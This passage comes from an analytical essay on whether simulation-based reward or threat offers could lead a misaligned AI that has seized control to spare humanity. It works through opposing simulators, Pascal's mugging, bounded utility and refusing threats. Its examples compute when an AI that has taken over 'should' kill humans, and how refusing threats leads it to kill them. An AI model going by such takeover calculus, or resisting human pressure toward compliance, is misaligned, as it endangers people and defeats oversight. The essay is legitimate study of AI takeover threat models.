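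This makes friendly simulators a serious possibility, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.3 to being in a simulation run by either humanity's descendants or AIs that took control from humans, and thinks humanity had a one in five chance of keeping control. If both groups would run equally many simulations, the probability is 0.06 that humanity's descendants are running the simulation and 0.24 that AIs are. A promise of 10 planets from the descendants is then worth 0.6 of a planet in expectation.

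If the AIs among the simulators don't care how humans fare, an AI that spares humans gives up an expected 0.7 planet when sparing them takes a whole planet, and 0.007 when it takes a hundredth of one. Sparing them is then slightly worse than killing them in the first case and much better in the second. But if only a quarter of those simulating AIs offered 10 planets for killing humans, they would have a combined probability of 0.06, and their offer would be worth an expected 0.6 planet, enough to cancel the friendly offer completely. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what victorious AIs would want from a younger one.

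Matolcsi also argues that friendly simulators are likely to share a motive. People building a dangerous technology, unsure whether they will survive it, have a reason to arrange help for those who don't survive. He expects most civilizations that build AI to go through this uncertainty, including those that survive. If so, civilizations that have never had contact could make much the same demand, because each once feared the same thing. He hopes AIs will read his proposal and take it as evidence of how civilizations like ours behave.

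The evidence is real but limited, because it shows only what someone wanted while his friends were in danger. Matolcsi admits that after a million years of safety, his future self might no longer see the point of giving up good planets for people in other worlds, which is why he wanted to commit himself now. A critic replied that such a promise can't bind anyone later, any more than a child's vow to spend his adult income on comic books can. A friendly simulator therefore has a known motive, but an AI can't be sure it will last until somebody can act on it.

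### Obelisks and the crowd of other simulators

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that enough simulators care about humans in particular. He says there are so many things to care about, and asks why simulators should bargain with an AI for humans "rather than giant gold obelisks".

A simulator who wants gold obelisks need not want humans dead. If such a simulator would reward the AI for building an obelisk on Mars, the AI could build one and leave the people on Earth alone. The demands to build obelisks and to spare humans conflict only where they compete for the same materials or time. The remark about obelisks therefore does little to support the claim that demands to spare humans meet equal demands to kill them. It better supports the claim that simulators who want humans alive may have very little weight to begin with.

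That could be enough for Soares's argument. Even without a rival demand, the AI should kill humans if so many other things are worth caring about that the probability of friendly simulators falls below 1/11. If sparing humans requires giving up only 0.01 planet, the threshold is roughly one in a thousand.

But obelisk-lovers who don't mind what happens to humans also make it less likely that the AI is in base reality. This reduces what the AI expects to lose by sparing humans, as the indifferent simulators did in the planets example.

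A similar difficulty arises if there are too many simulators. Matolcsi concedes that he may be underestimating how many good reasons there are to simulate our world, but he thinks it unlikely that many other explanations of who is simulating Earth are about as probable as his own.

He gives no argument for this beyond his sense of what is salient, which is weak evidence because humans naturally think first of simulators who are interested in them. Still, the concession covers two different situations. The other simulators may be historians or engineers who want nothing in particular done to the humans, in which case they reduce the friendly weight without creating an opposing one. Or some of them may want outcomes that humans would get in the way of. Only the second situation gives the AI an extra reason to kill, and we can't say how strong that reason is without knowing what those simulators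 are trying to achieve.

### Would the heirs of crows make rival demands?

One of Matolcsi's readers applied his argument to humans. If an AI should be good to humans because humanity's heirs might be simulating it, then humans should be good to crows, whales and elephants. In some other history, crows built a civilization and a friendly AI, and their heirs might be simulating us to see how we treat crows.

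Matolcsi agreed that we should treat animals well, but thought the two cases were very different. He didn't expect many future humans to simulate worlds where crows built an industrial civilization and primates never got beyond baboons, in order to reward the crows for being kind to the baboons. The heirs of crows would probably care no more about their distant, less intelligent relatives than we care about ours. He pointed out that no crow lived through a war against primates 50 million years ago wishing that someone would promise such a reward, whereas humanity's heirs may include people who lived through the arrival of AI and remember fearing for their families.

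The reader also made an argument about weight, using purely illustrative figures. Seen from the Triassic, the ancestors of crocodiles might have had a 20% chance of eventually producing a friendly AI of their own, while humans who made one might account for only 0.01% of possible histories. The crocodiles' heirs would then have 2,000 times the weight of ours, so an AI looking for powerful partners might do better to find out what those heirs want.

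Even a factor of 2,000 doesn't create an opposing demand. Heirs of crocodiles who want crocodiles to flourish may be satisfied if the AI protects both crocodiles and humans. They would conflict with us only if, say, they wanted humans gone because humans hunt crocodiles, and the AI couldn't just stop the hunting. All these heirs might also favor a general rule that the powerful leave weaker species alive, which would help humans. The exchange does reveal a gap in Matolcsi's case, because an AI has no obvious reason to consider only histories in which humans won. But we don't know what would be demanded in the other histories, and most of the demands the reader proposed were for kindness to somebody.

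### Whether ignorance makes probabilities cancel

Two people discussing Roko's basilisk had a longer dispute about what, if anything, we can know about an extorter. One was afraid of the basilisk and wanted a good reason not to be. The other said we have no idea how a superintelligence would make decisions and can't know what it would want from us. He asked what would happen if two possible AIs hated each other, and the second would torture anyone who helped create the first.

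The frightened participant answered that ignorance of this kind doesn't make the probabilities cancel. We can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but we can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. He similarly thought that an AI that tortures people for not helping it was more likely than one that tortures people for giving in to the first AI. He also didn't think every AI would have an opposite. The exact opposite of an AI that wants to cover the universe in spherical planets of water would be one with a strange and complicated aversion to such planets, which humans are much less likely to build.

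He was right that being unable to predict the details doesn't rule out predicting a general tendency. But he lacked the kind of knowledge we have in chess, where we know that Stockfish assigns a high value to its queen because we know the rules and have seen it play. As the skeptic replied, we have no comparable theory of how superintelligences bargain with people who can only imagine them, and no record of their doing it. A simple story about an extorter is easier to think of than a complicated one, but that isn't much evidence that the extorter exists.

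The skeptic also gave a reason to think friendly AIs might be the largest single group. Attempts to give an AI human values will all aim for roughly the same values, so the AIs from attempts that succeed, or nearly succeed, will resemble one another, while failures could produce AIs with any goal. If 10% of attempts succeed and the other 90% are spread evenly over 1,000 unrelated goals, each of those goals has a share of 0.09%, less than a hundredth of the friendly share.

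His opponent thought that the failures might act together, since all of them would gain from frightening humans into building them. The skeptic saw no reason to expect this, because their goals would differ from each other as much as from ours. The same disagreement applies to the AI and its simulators. The failures outnumber the successes nine to one, so if they all demanded the death of humans, they would easily outweigh the friendly group. But if they have 1,000 unrelated goals, most of which have nothing to do with humans in other worlds, the friendly group may face hardly any opposition, however small it is.

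The basilisk and its rival each had a reason to deter people from helping the other, because only one of them could come into existence. It is much less clear who would lose anything if an AI in another world let its humans live.

### Asking who the opposing demander is

If a critic says that an opposing demand offsets a friendly one, we can reasonably ask who is making the opposing demand, what they would gain from it, and what evidence there is that they exist. The same questions apply to the friendly demand. Matolcsi's friendly demander is a civilization that survived the creation of AI and wants to save people like its own ancestors. The evidence for it is that several people approaching that danger have said they would like to make such an offer. This is some evidence but not proof, since they may change their minds or never have the power to make the offer.

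The alien in *If Anyone Builds It*, who would be upset if an AI failed to kill the humans, is a weaker case because it has no reason for its demand. Neither does the simulator modeled on Martin's perverse master. A civilization that wanted to find the most ruthless young AIs would at least have a purpose, but someone would need to explain why it valued ruthlessness and why its test had to reward the killing itself.

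A better candidate came up in the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal. An AI that had already killed its makers might simulate many young AIs like its former self and leave them free to pursue their goals. A young AI that expected to be in one of those simulations would have less reason to fear the simulators who want humans alive. The victorious AI would do this so that AIs in its own position never gave up a planet for an imagined reward. The evidence for this possibility is indirect, but it should get more weight as humanity's prospects fall, since such AIs would then control more worlds. Whether such an AI would go as far as rewarding others for killing humans is a separate question.

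After the AI has weighed every demander it can identify, countless others will remain. Greaves's idea of simple cluelessness helps here. If the AI has no evidence about the rest, it can let the unidentified friends of humanity offset the unidentified enemies, and decide based on the demanders it knows something about. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1 to each of those unidentified groups, and 0.02 to Matolcsi's civilization. With 10 planets at stake in each case, the net incentive to spare humans is 0.2 planets. This is less than the expected loss of 0.78 planets if sparing humans means giving up a whole planet, but far more than the expected loss of 0.0078 if they need only a hundredth of one. A critic who can identify a hostile simulator with a probability of 0.02, also with 10 planets at stake, reduces the incentive to zero. A critic who merely imagines another enemy doesn't change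 the incentive, because that enemy belongs to the unidentified group and the AI can just as easily imagine another friend to offset it.

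## Telling a Pascal's mugging from an ordinary gamble

The stakes in the planets example were small. When the AI gave the friendly simulator a probability of 0.02 and its rival 0.01, an offer of 10 planets was too little to persuade it to spare humans. But a defender of the argument could imagine a simulator who offers a trillion planets, and a probability of one in a billion would then be more than enough. If the argument has to rely on huge rewards at tiny probabilities, critics are right to compare it with Pascal's mugging.

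### A threat against strangers and a promise of happy days

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It* with Soares, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, it is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and the mugger's number, with four, is far larger.

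Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that judges hypotheses by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It assigns a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to express it, regardless of how much time or memory the program would use. Since 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, naming it makes the mugger's story only a little longer and a little less probable, while increasing the number of victims enormously. Yudkowsky imagines a probability with a string of zeros after the decimal point as long as the Bible. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives a number practically as large as 3↑↑↑↑3.

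Two years later, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retold the story as a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun. In exchange for Pascal's wallet, the mugger offers to come back the next day with double the money in it, then with ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet. Pascal replies that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less credible than a promise of 100.

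The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, puts no upper limit on the value of additional days, and doesn't mind risk or delay. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair exchange. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. By Pascal's figures, that promise is worth 100 happy days, compared with one for the money, so he hands over his wallet.

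Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal a reward and makes no threat, so a policy of never giving in to threats would not have stopped Pascal from handing over his money. As with the rewards and penalties in the planets example, the expected-value calculation depends only on the difference between obeying and refusing. Matolcsi therefore can't escape the comparison with Pascal's mugging merely by pointing out that his simulators offer rewards.

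### Why balance fails when the stakes are vast

The obvious reply to the mugger is that he might kill the people only if he *does* get the five dollars. One of the first readers to comment on Yudkowsky's post made this reply and concluded that the two possibilities seem to cancel.

Yudkowsky had already explained why he didn't think this would work. He thought Pascal's original wager was easy to answer because there are many possible gods and every reward is infinite, so one can argue that the rewards cancel. (Leben's argument about infinite losses went wrong in the same way.) Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. Otherwise, the AI's choice will depend entirely on whatever tiny differences remain.

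Suppose an AI assigns a probability of one in a trillion to a simulator who wants humans alive, and a probability lower by one part in a million to a rival who wants them dead. The difference is 10⁻¹⁸. If each offers 10 planets, the net incentive to spare humans is 10⁻¹⁷ of a planet, and the AI can ignore both. If each offers 10²⁰ planets, the net incentive is 100 planets, and the AI should spare humans even if it must give up a planet to do so. If the two probabilities were swapped, the AI should kill humans even if it had to give up 99 planets to do so.

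An equally small mismatch hardly matters when the stakes are modest. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* lower by one part in a million, an offer of 10 planets on each side gives a net incentive of 0.000002 planet, far less than the 0.006 planet the AI expects to lose by sparing humans when they need only a hundredth of a planet. A critic who argues that the offers cancel therefore needs only a near-balance against the ten-planet offer, but a perfect balance against the 10²⁰-planet one.

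Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that the cancellation can be perfect. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger points out that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the mugger down. Pascal had overlooked this because the mugger had drawn his attention only to what might happen if he agreed. For every fantastic outcome of handing over the wallet, the stranger says, Pascal can find an equally likely and equally good outcome of keeping it, so he can ignore both sets.

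They allow that some of these outcomes may really be more likely than others, but hold that Pascal's evidence gives him no reason to expect more from one set than from the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and where it applies, the expected values cancel exactly, however large the stakes. But any evidence that favors one side, even slightly, brings the problem back. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that such evidence exists, because people do what they say more often than chance would predict.

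Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's word shouldn't make Pascal believe him. Somebody with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet, so asking for one suggests that he has no such powers. This is a convincing reason to distrust the mugger, but it is less helpful for showing that the two sides are equal. If the request makes the promised reward less likely than a reward for refusing, the difference favors keeping the wallet, and with 1,000 quadrillion days on each side, that difference may outweigh anything else in Pascal's life. He would keep his money, but his choice would still depend on the supposed rewards from the Seventh Dimension. The stranger concedes that if the two sides weren't equivalent, maybe Pascal should take the offer.

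Opposing demands are even less likely to match exactly for an AI deciding whether to kill humans, because its evidence about friendly simulators is so different from its evidence about hostile ones. So if it takes unlimited stakes seriously, it can't rely on those demands to cancel, and it needs some other way to stop tiny probabilities from determining what it does.

### A ceiling on value

The mugger can't raise his offer forever if there is a limit to how good anything can be for Pascal. Suppose nothing could be worth more to him than a million happy days. At one chance in 10 quadrillion, the best possible promise would be worth one ten-billionth of a day, and he would keep his wallet. Philosophers would say his utility is bounded. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes Aumann's argument for bounded utility. If utility had no bound, then for any probability above zero,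 however small, some prize would be so good that a gamble with just that chance of winning it would be better than a long and happy life.

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, found a mathematical reason for bounding utility. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), he considers an agent that gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has seen. He also assumes a computable limit on how quickly those probabilities shrink. He proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

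The proof uses a sequence of numbers that overtakes every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc constructs hypotheses whose utilities grow as quickly as this sequence. Their probabilities can't shrink fast enough to offset that growth, so for infinitely many hypotheses, utility multiplied by probability has an absolute value of at least 1. Expected utility is the sum of these products, so it doesn't converge. The agent's hypotheses already include every promise a mugger could make, so this happens even if no mugger appears.

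De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If its utility has no upper or lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so it can't use expected utility to choose between them. He assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, but admits that this is questionable, comparing it to caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a paperclipper that wants real paperclips, though he thinks a more general version may be possible. Considering fewer hypotheses or using certain uncomputable utility functions could avoid the problem, but he suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest solution.

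Opposing demands can cancel only if each side has a total. The inequality used for the planets example adds up weights multiplied by stakes, so it works only if both totals exist. If no stake is above 10 planets and the weights sum to at most 1, neither total can exceed 10 planets. If the AI admits demanders with stakes of every size, the totals may not exist, in which case the demands don't sum to zero or to any other value.

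A bound also has drawbacks. Suppose an AI values *x* planets at *x*/(*x* + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A million planets are worth about 0.999 to it and a trillion are worth almost exactly 1. It would therefore choose a certain million over a 99.8% chance of a trillion. Many people would find that much too cautious for an AI that is supposed to want planets.

The bound limits how much a demander can promise, but this AI may still act on a small probability if the demand is small enough. Suppose it expects to settle a billion planets if it is in base reality, and to get nothing in a simulation unless it spares humans. Giving up one of those planets to spare humans lowers its utility by about 10⁻¹⁵, while going from nothing to 10 planets raises it by about 0.0099. With no rival simulator to consider, the AI should spare humans even if its chance of that reward is only one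 in a trillion.

### Ignoring small chances

Another response is to ignore any possibility whose probability falls below some threshold. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* objects that any threshold is arbitrary, and that what falls below it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A risk of one in 100 per century is the same as a risk of one in 5.2 billion per minute. If the threshold lies between those two figures, one would ignore the risk when it is stated per minute but not when it is stated per century.

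The same thing could happen to the friendly simulators. An AI might give them a combined probability of 0.2, then sort them into a million equally likely types by exactly how long each wants humans to live freely on Earth. Each type would have a probability of 0.0000002. With a threshold of one in a million, the AI would ignore every type, and so ignore a possibility to which it gives a one-in-five chance. To avoid this, it would have to apply the threshold to the overall chance that sparing humans earns a reward. That seems sensible here, but it requires the AI to decide which possibilities to group together.

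Even if the AI always groups possibilities sensibly, a threshold has odd effects. Imagine a series of gambles that starts with one planet for certain. Each step multiplies the prize by 10 and cuts the probability of winning by 1%, so each step looks like an improvement. After 2,061 steps the probability is just over one in a billion, and after 2,062 it is just under. An AI with a threshold of one in a billion would sacrifice a great deal for the gamble at step 2,061 and nothing for the next one, which has a prize ten times as large and 99% of the probability. But an AI that accepted every step would end up preferring a minuscule chance of an enormous prize to the planet it started with. An AI with bounded utility would also have to stop somewhere, though less abruptly.

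Hiller and Hasan reject the idea that a risk can be ignored just because its probability is tiny. They think a driver should count the very slight risk that driving will make climate change worse, because staying at home is not equally likely to do the same harm. On their view, Pascal can keep ordinary small risks in his calculations and drop only those with a matching opposite, but the match must again be exact.

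### Making large promises less credible

Pascal started on a better defense when he said he would believe a promise of 100 livres more readily than one of 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. Pascal goes wrong later, when he gives a single probability that the mugger will keep any promise, before hearing how large it is.

The EA Forum describes a systematic version of this defense, in which the chance that anyone can affect 10ⁿ people is roughly one in 10ⁿ. A mugger who threatens ten times as many people is then a tenth as credible, so he gains nothing by raising the number.

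Hiller and Hasan show how a mugger could respond. Their Pascal agrees that the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss falls at the same rate as *x* rises. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who arranges that whenever the mugger promises *x* days, 2ˣ others will silently promise the same. Pascal's expected reward is now infinite. He gives the whole story a probability of only one in 1,000 quadrillion, but an infinite sum divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite. He can make the total negligible by having his probabilities fall much faster. But when the mugger asks what reason he has for that rule, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, Pascal admits he has none.

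A penalty of this kind could also make an AI that has just taken over the world almost certain that it is in a simulation, which would be very good for humans. EA Forum's version is based on the number of people affected, but a paperclipper would presumably count planets. The AI may be about to decide the fate of a billion planets if it is in base reality, but only 10 are at stake if it is in Matolcsi's simulation. It would therefore penalize the hypothesis that it is in base reality a hundred million times more heavily.

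It would also be hard to believe. Yudkowsky considered a related penalty on hypotheses that need a lot of computation, and asked whether it meant he should believe the galaxies were tiny lights on a painted backdrop. An AI would be making the same kind of inference if it concluded that it was in a simulation merely because the real universe would be so large.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend advising Pascal to allow for the possibility that he is mistaken about his own expected utilities. They discuss how much this would help him plan for future muggings. Allowing for mistakes matters far more for Pascal than for an AI considering Matolcsi's offer. A one-in-1,000 chance of an error in the reasoning is ten trillion times the probability on which Pascal gave up his wallet, but it would barely change a probability of 0.2.

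### What size of probability the ten-planet offer needs

A case can be a Pascal's mugging even if the mugger has no magic powers. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) starts with a stranger in a pub asking for a pint, and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. A small probability of a large benefit isn't enough to make a case a mugging. The EA Forum gives the example of voting in an election, which most people don't regard as a mugging.

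A more useful test is to compare the reward with what must be given up for it. Bostrom's mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days for one, so Pascal should accept even if the chance that the mugger delivers is only slightly better than one in 1,000 quadrillion. Nobody can estimate a chance that small with any confidence. Matolcsi offers 10 planets for one, so if no one else makes a competing offer, the AI should accept only if it sees more than one chance in 11 of being in his simulation. The AI may misjudge that chance, but only in the way anyone can misjudge an ordinary gamble.

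If the true probability is far lower, the offer fails without becoming a mugging. At one chance in a million, 10 planets have an expected value of 0.00001 planets, so the AI should keep the planet it has. Matolcsi's proposal would become a mugging only if the simulators compensated for the low probability by raising the reward to millions of planets. He allows for this, since he calls the figure of 10 made up and says that future people will choose both the reward and the number of simulations so that the AI finds the deal worthwhile.

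Whether the result is a mugging depends on whether humans increase the number of simulations or the size of the reward. Suppose that for every million worlds where a misaligned AI takes over, there is one where humans succeed. If the successful world runs a single simulation, an AI that has just taken over has about one chance in a million of being in it, and the reward must exceed a million planets. If the successful world runs a million simulations, the chance is about one half, and the AI will accept anything above one planet. The total reward is about the same in each case. An AI that maximizes expected planets has no reason to prefer either arrangement, but one that ignores chances below one in 100,000 would reject the first and accept the second. Matolcsi prefers many simulations with small rewards largely for this reason. He isn't convinced that the AI will maximize expected utility,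 and he wants it to have a substantial chance of being in a simulation.

That works only if successful worlds exist, or count in the AI's calculation as if they did. If the AI doubts that anyone would run such simulations, a promise to run more of them may not help. Suppose it gives the scheme a one-in-a-million chance of being carried out. On one common way of reasoning, its chance of being in one of the scheme's simulations is then at most one in a million, whether the scheme involves a thousand simulations or a billion. Some other ways of reasoning about one's own location would let the larger number raise the probability, but then the simulators would be doing what the mugger's Boss did when she surrounded Pascal with extra muggers.

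Matolcsi's simulators can explain better than the mugger why anyone so powerful would want something so small. Hiller and Hasan's stranger found it suspicious that a being with unlimited powers would need a wallet. The simulators want AIs in other worlds, where the simulators have no power, to expect a reward for sparing people. They don't need the planet that the AI gives up.

### Would an AI that accepts such offers ever take over?

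One of Matolcsi's readers objected that any AI willing to accept his argument would be open to Pascal's muggings in general. Others would soon learn to exploit it, so it would never take over the world. The AIs humans have to worry about would then be the ones that ignore offers like this.

The last part of the objection is plausible for an AI that can be mugged. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the same point about himself. If he let an extremely unlikely threat dominate his decisions, anyone could control him by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers, and word would get around. Such an AI could lose a planet to the first human who made a threat with a large enough number in it.

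But accepting the ten-planet offer doesn't require this weakness. An AI that ignored every probability below one in 100 would refuse both Yudkowsky's mugger and Bostrom's, and could still accept 10 planets at a probability of 0.2. When another reader suggested that the plan would work only if someone designed an AI to be muggable, a defender replied that it doesn't depend on mugging, because it leaves the AI with more resources in expectation. In the planets example with no rival, sparing humans is worth 2 planets on average and killing them is worth 0.8, so an AI that refused the offer to look tough would lose 1.2 planets on average.

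The reader wasn't satisfied, and compared the offer to a bet with someone who has tossed a coin, looked at it, and then proposed odds of 99 to 1 on heads. You should be suspicious, because the other person's willingness to bet is evidence about how the coin landed. Similarly, the simulators know whether the AI is in a simulation and the AI doesn't, so it should ask whether it would be more likely to come across the offer in base reality or in a simulation.

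It seems the AI would come across the offer both in base reality and in a simulation. People who are about to lose control of an AI have good reason to write down such offers, whether or not anyone will ever honor them, and a civilization that simulated its own past would presumably include what people wrote then. Reading the offer should therefore do little to change the AI's estimate of whether it is in a simulation. The reader's comparison would be stronger if humans made the offer only in worlds where they expected to lose, because then finding it would be evidence of being in base reality.

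The objection does rule out one way of rescuing the argument. If friendly simulators turn out to be very improbable and defenders respond by promising vast rewards, their argument will work only on an AI that acts on tiny probabilities of vast rewards. The reader expects such an AI to fall victim to someone else first.

### An AI that laughs the whole thing off

One way Matolcsi says his plan could fail is that a real AI might not do the calculation at all. Asked to give up a tangible planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen, the AI might dismiss the argument and take the planet. He guesses that an AI with this mentality wouldn't manage the complicated plotting needed to take over, but he notes that some people are very shrewd about politics and deception and would still never take an argument about simulations seriously. Later in the discussion, he called this kind of dismissal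 quite plausible.

Yudkowsky admitted to a similar reaction, saying he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give the mugger five dollars. In 2007 he worried that an AI would lack this instinct, because a computer runs its code without checking whether the result is reasonable. He was thinking of an AI programmed to compute expected utilities. An AI that learned to reason from human examples might also have learned to dismiss the mugger.

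That would be very bad for humans, but it wouldn't show that the argument is wrong. If the AI's evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for friendly simulators and nothing for a rival, an AI that kills humans without thinking about simulators is making a mistake by its own standards, and it loses 1.2 planets on average. The possibility of dismissal does reduce the protection humans can expect. If there is an even chance that the AI will never consider the offer, even a perfect offer saves them at most half the time.

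One reader made a similar but distinct claim, that the AI wouldn't be bothered by simulation arguments because it would understand them better than we do. He thought humans are confused about how to reason about their own location, and wrongly assume that an AI will be confused in the same way. If he is right, the AI isn't overlooking a good offer, because the probability of 0.2 came from bad reasoning. He didn't say what probability better reasoning would give.

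## Deciding whether to ignore threats as a policy

In the planets example, an AI that simply maximized expected planets gave in to penalties because it treated them as fixed. But a simulator that can predict the AI may threaten it only because it expects the AI to yield. An AI that reliably ignores threats might face fewer of them. This gives it a reason to ignore threats even if they are probable and all push it toward the same action.

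### What makes a demand a threat

A threat meets two conditions. First, if the target refuses, the threatener does something that leaves the target worse off than its baseline, meaning what it would have had if the threatener had taken no interest in influencing it. Second, the threatener plans to do this only to change the target's behavior. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes threats in much the same way. The threatener wants something from the target and says that it will otherwise do something harmful that it would normally have no interest in doing.

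One of their test scenarios is a clear case of a threat. David runs a restaurant, and a fraudulent company called ScamCo offers to list it in an online directory for a hefty fee. When he declines, ScamCo says it will spread damaging rumors about his business unless he pays. The rumors would leave David worse off than if ScamCo had never heard of him, and ScamCo has no reason to spend money spreading them except to make him pay. By contrast, a rival that said it would open next door unless David sold up would only be warning him if it expected to profit from opening whatever he did.

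A simulator threatens an AI in the same sense if it confiscates planets purely to discourage the AI from killing humans. Habdank's optimizer is a borderline case. It would end a simulation that had become less useful to it even if this deterred no AI, so it wouldn't be threatening anyone if it existed. But Habdank chose its goal to deter AIs. An AI with a rule against giving in to threats would have no reason to defy such an optimizer if it were real, but it might object to people teaching it to believe in one.

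### Why refusing can prevent threats

In one example, a simulator wants AIs to spare humans and values an AI's compliance as much as 2 planets of its own. If the AI refuses, the simulator gives up 0.5 planet to enforce the penalty and has no use for what it confiscates. The simulator predicts how likely the AI is to yield before deciding whether to threaten it.

If the AI never yields, the simulator loses 0.5 planets by making the threat and gains nothing. If the AI yields 30% of the time, the simulator gains 2 planets with a probability of 0.3 and loses 0.5 with a probability of 0.7, for an average gain of 0.25 planets. If the AI yields only 10% of the time, the simulator loses 0.25 planets on average. It breaks even if the AI yields 20% of the time.

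In general, let *g* be what the threatener gains if the target yields, *k* what it costs to carry out the threat, and *y* the probability of yielding. The threat pays only if *yg* is greater than (1 − *y*)*k*, or

*y* > *k*/(*g* + *k*).

An AI can deter threateners without refusing every time, but it must refuse more reliably when punishing it takes fewer resources. If enforcement uses only 0.01 planet, the simulator breaks even when the AI yields about once in 200 times.

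The punishment Nelson had in mind, switching off a copy of the AI, may use no resources. But the simulator must first build and run the copy, which uses resources even if the AI yields. If running the copy uses 0.1 planet's worth of resources and switching it off uses none, the threat benefits the simulator on average only if the AI yields more than 5% of the time.

These calculations assume that the threatener acts on its prediction. The same condition matters in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in another only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind. A logical reasoner takes only the second box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In a variant that Soares describes, someone fills both boxes regardless of what you will do, so a logical reasoner takes both. Similarly, refusing prevents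 a threat only if the threatener would have treated a more compliant AI differently.

### How refusal differs from cancellation

A policy of refusing to give in to threats can remove a threat even when no opposing threat cancels it. Suppose that the simulators who want humans alive have a probability of 0.2, that they threaten a penalty of 10 planets for killing humans, and that nobody wants humans dead. If sparing humans means giving up 1 planet, an AI that takes the threat as fixed will spare them, because killing them would leave it 1.2 planets below its baseline on average. But if the simulators foresee that the AI will refuse, and so don't threaten it, it can kill the humans and end up 0.8 planets above its baseline on average.

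Refusing is risky because the simulators might punish the AI anyway. If the AI thinks that either all of them will drop the threat or none will, refusing is better only when it assigns a probability above 0.6 to all of them dropping it.

The AI may also face rival simulators, who have a probability of 0.1 and use the same penalties to get humans killed. Giving in to the stronger side, as before, leaves the AI 1.0 planet below its baseline on average. Refusing both sides leaves it 0.7 above if the threats disappear and 1.3 below if they don't, so refusing is better if the chance that they disappear is above 0.15. Refusal can be attractive even when opposing threats don't balance, because an AI that gives in to one side still faces the other's penalties.

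If the two sides balance, with a probability of 0.2 each, their threats no longer affect the AI's choice but still leave it worse off. The AI kills the humans and ends up 1.4 planets below its baseline on average, whereas it would have been 0.6 above if nobody had threatened it. Successful refusal avoids this loss because it stops anyone from making the threats.

In all these cases, the AI that refuses goes on to kill the humans. A refusal policy protects the AI from pressure, but it is bad for humans when the pressure is on their behalf.

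### Soares on threatening an AI into generosity

Soares uses this reasoning against a plan for getting half the reachable universe from a misaligned AI. Under this plan, humans somehow train the AI to care only about its own reward signal, which can't go above 1. In the few worlds where humans survive, they run a huge number of copies of the AI and give a reward of 0 to any copy that tries to betray them. An AI that expects to be one of those copies would seem to do better by handing over half the universe.

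Soares says this is a threat, because humans would spend resources to make the AI worse off, hoping to change what it does. He thinks an AI that gives in will attract threats and have many copies with an average reward of about 0.5, while an AI that refuses will very likely have a single copy with a reward of 1.

Humans might run the copies and punish them anyway, in which case refusing leaves the AI with less reward. Soares answers that humans would have to be able to tell that the AI doesn't give in to threats, see that punishing it would achieve nothing, and still spend resources on it. People who defend the threat because it might work have admitted that they wouldn't carry it out if they knew it was useless. And if humans would punish the AI for no particular reason, he says, it can't stop them, so it might as well ignore them.

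That last step does not follow. If humans punished every AI that refused, and no others, they would be responding to what the AI did, even if they never considered whether their threats were worth making. An AI facing only such people would lose by refusing.

Soares has a better answer to this case, which is that the AI has to refuse even threateners who are genuinely too foolish to drop a useless threat. If it gave in to them, cleverer agents would have a reason to make themselves just as foolish and hide that they had done so on purpose. He presents this as a fairly strong guess about which threateners an AI would meet. He accepts that if it expected to meet only genuine fools, it might do better to give in.

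### Paying one extorter attracts others

The skeptic in the exchange about Roko's basilisk argued that giving in to the most eager extorters gives other agents a reason to start extorting in the opposite direction. He compared this to danegeld, the money medieval English kings paid Viking raiders to leave, which gave the raiders a reason to come back.

In the planets example, suppose simulators with a probability of 0.2 threaten the AI to protect humans. Others, also with a probability of 0.2, want humans dead but won't spend resources on a threat unless they expect it to work. As long as they make no threat, an AI that yields spares the humans and stays at its baseline. But once they learn that it yields, they make the opposite threat. Sparing humans then leaves the AI 2.0 planets below its baseline on average, while killing them leaves it only 1.4 below, so it kills them. The first group's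 threat has failed to protect humans, and the AI is worse off than if it had ignored all threats from the start.

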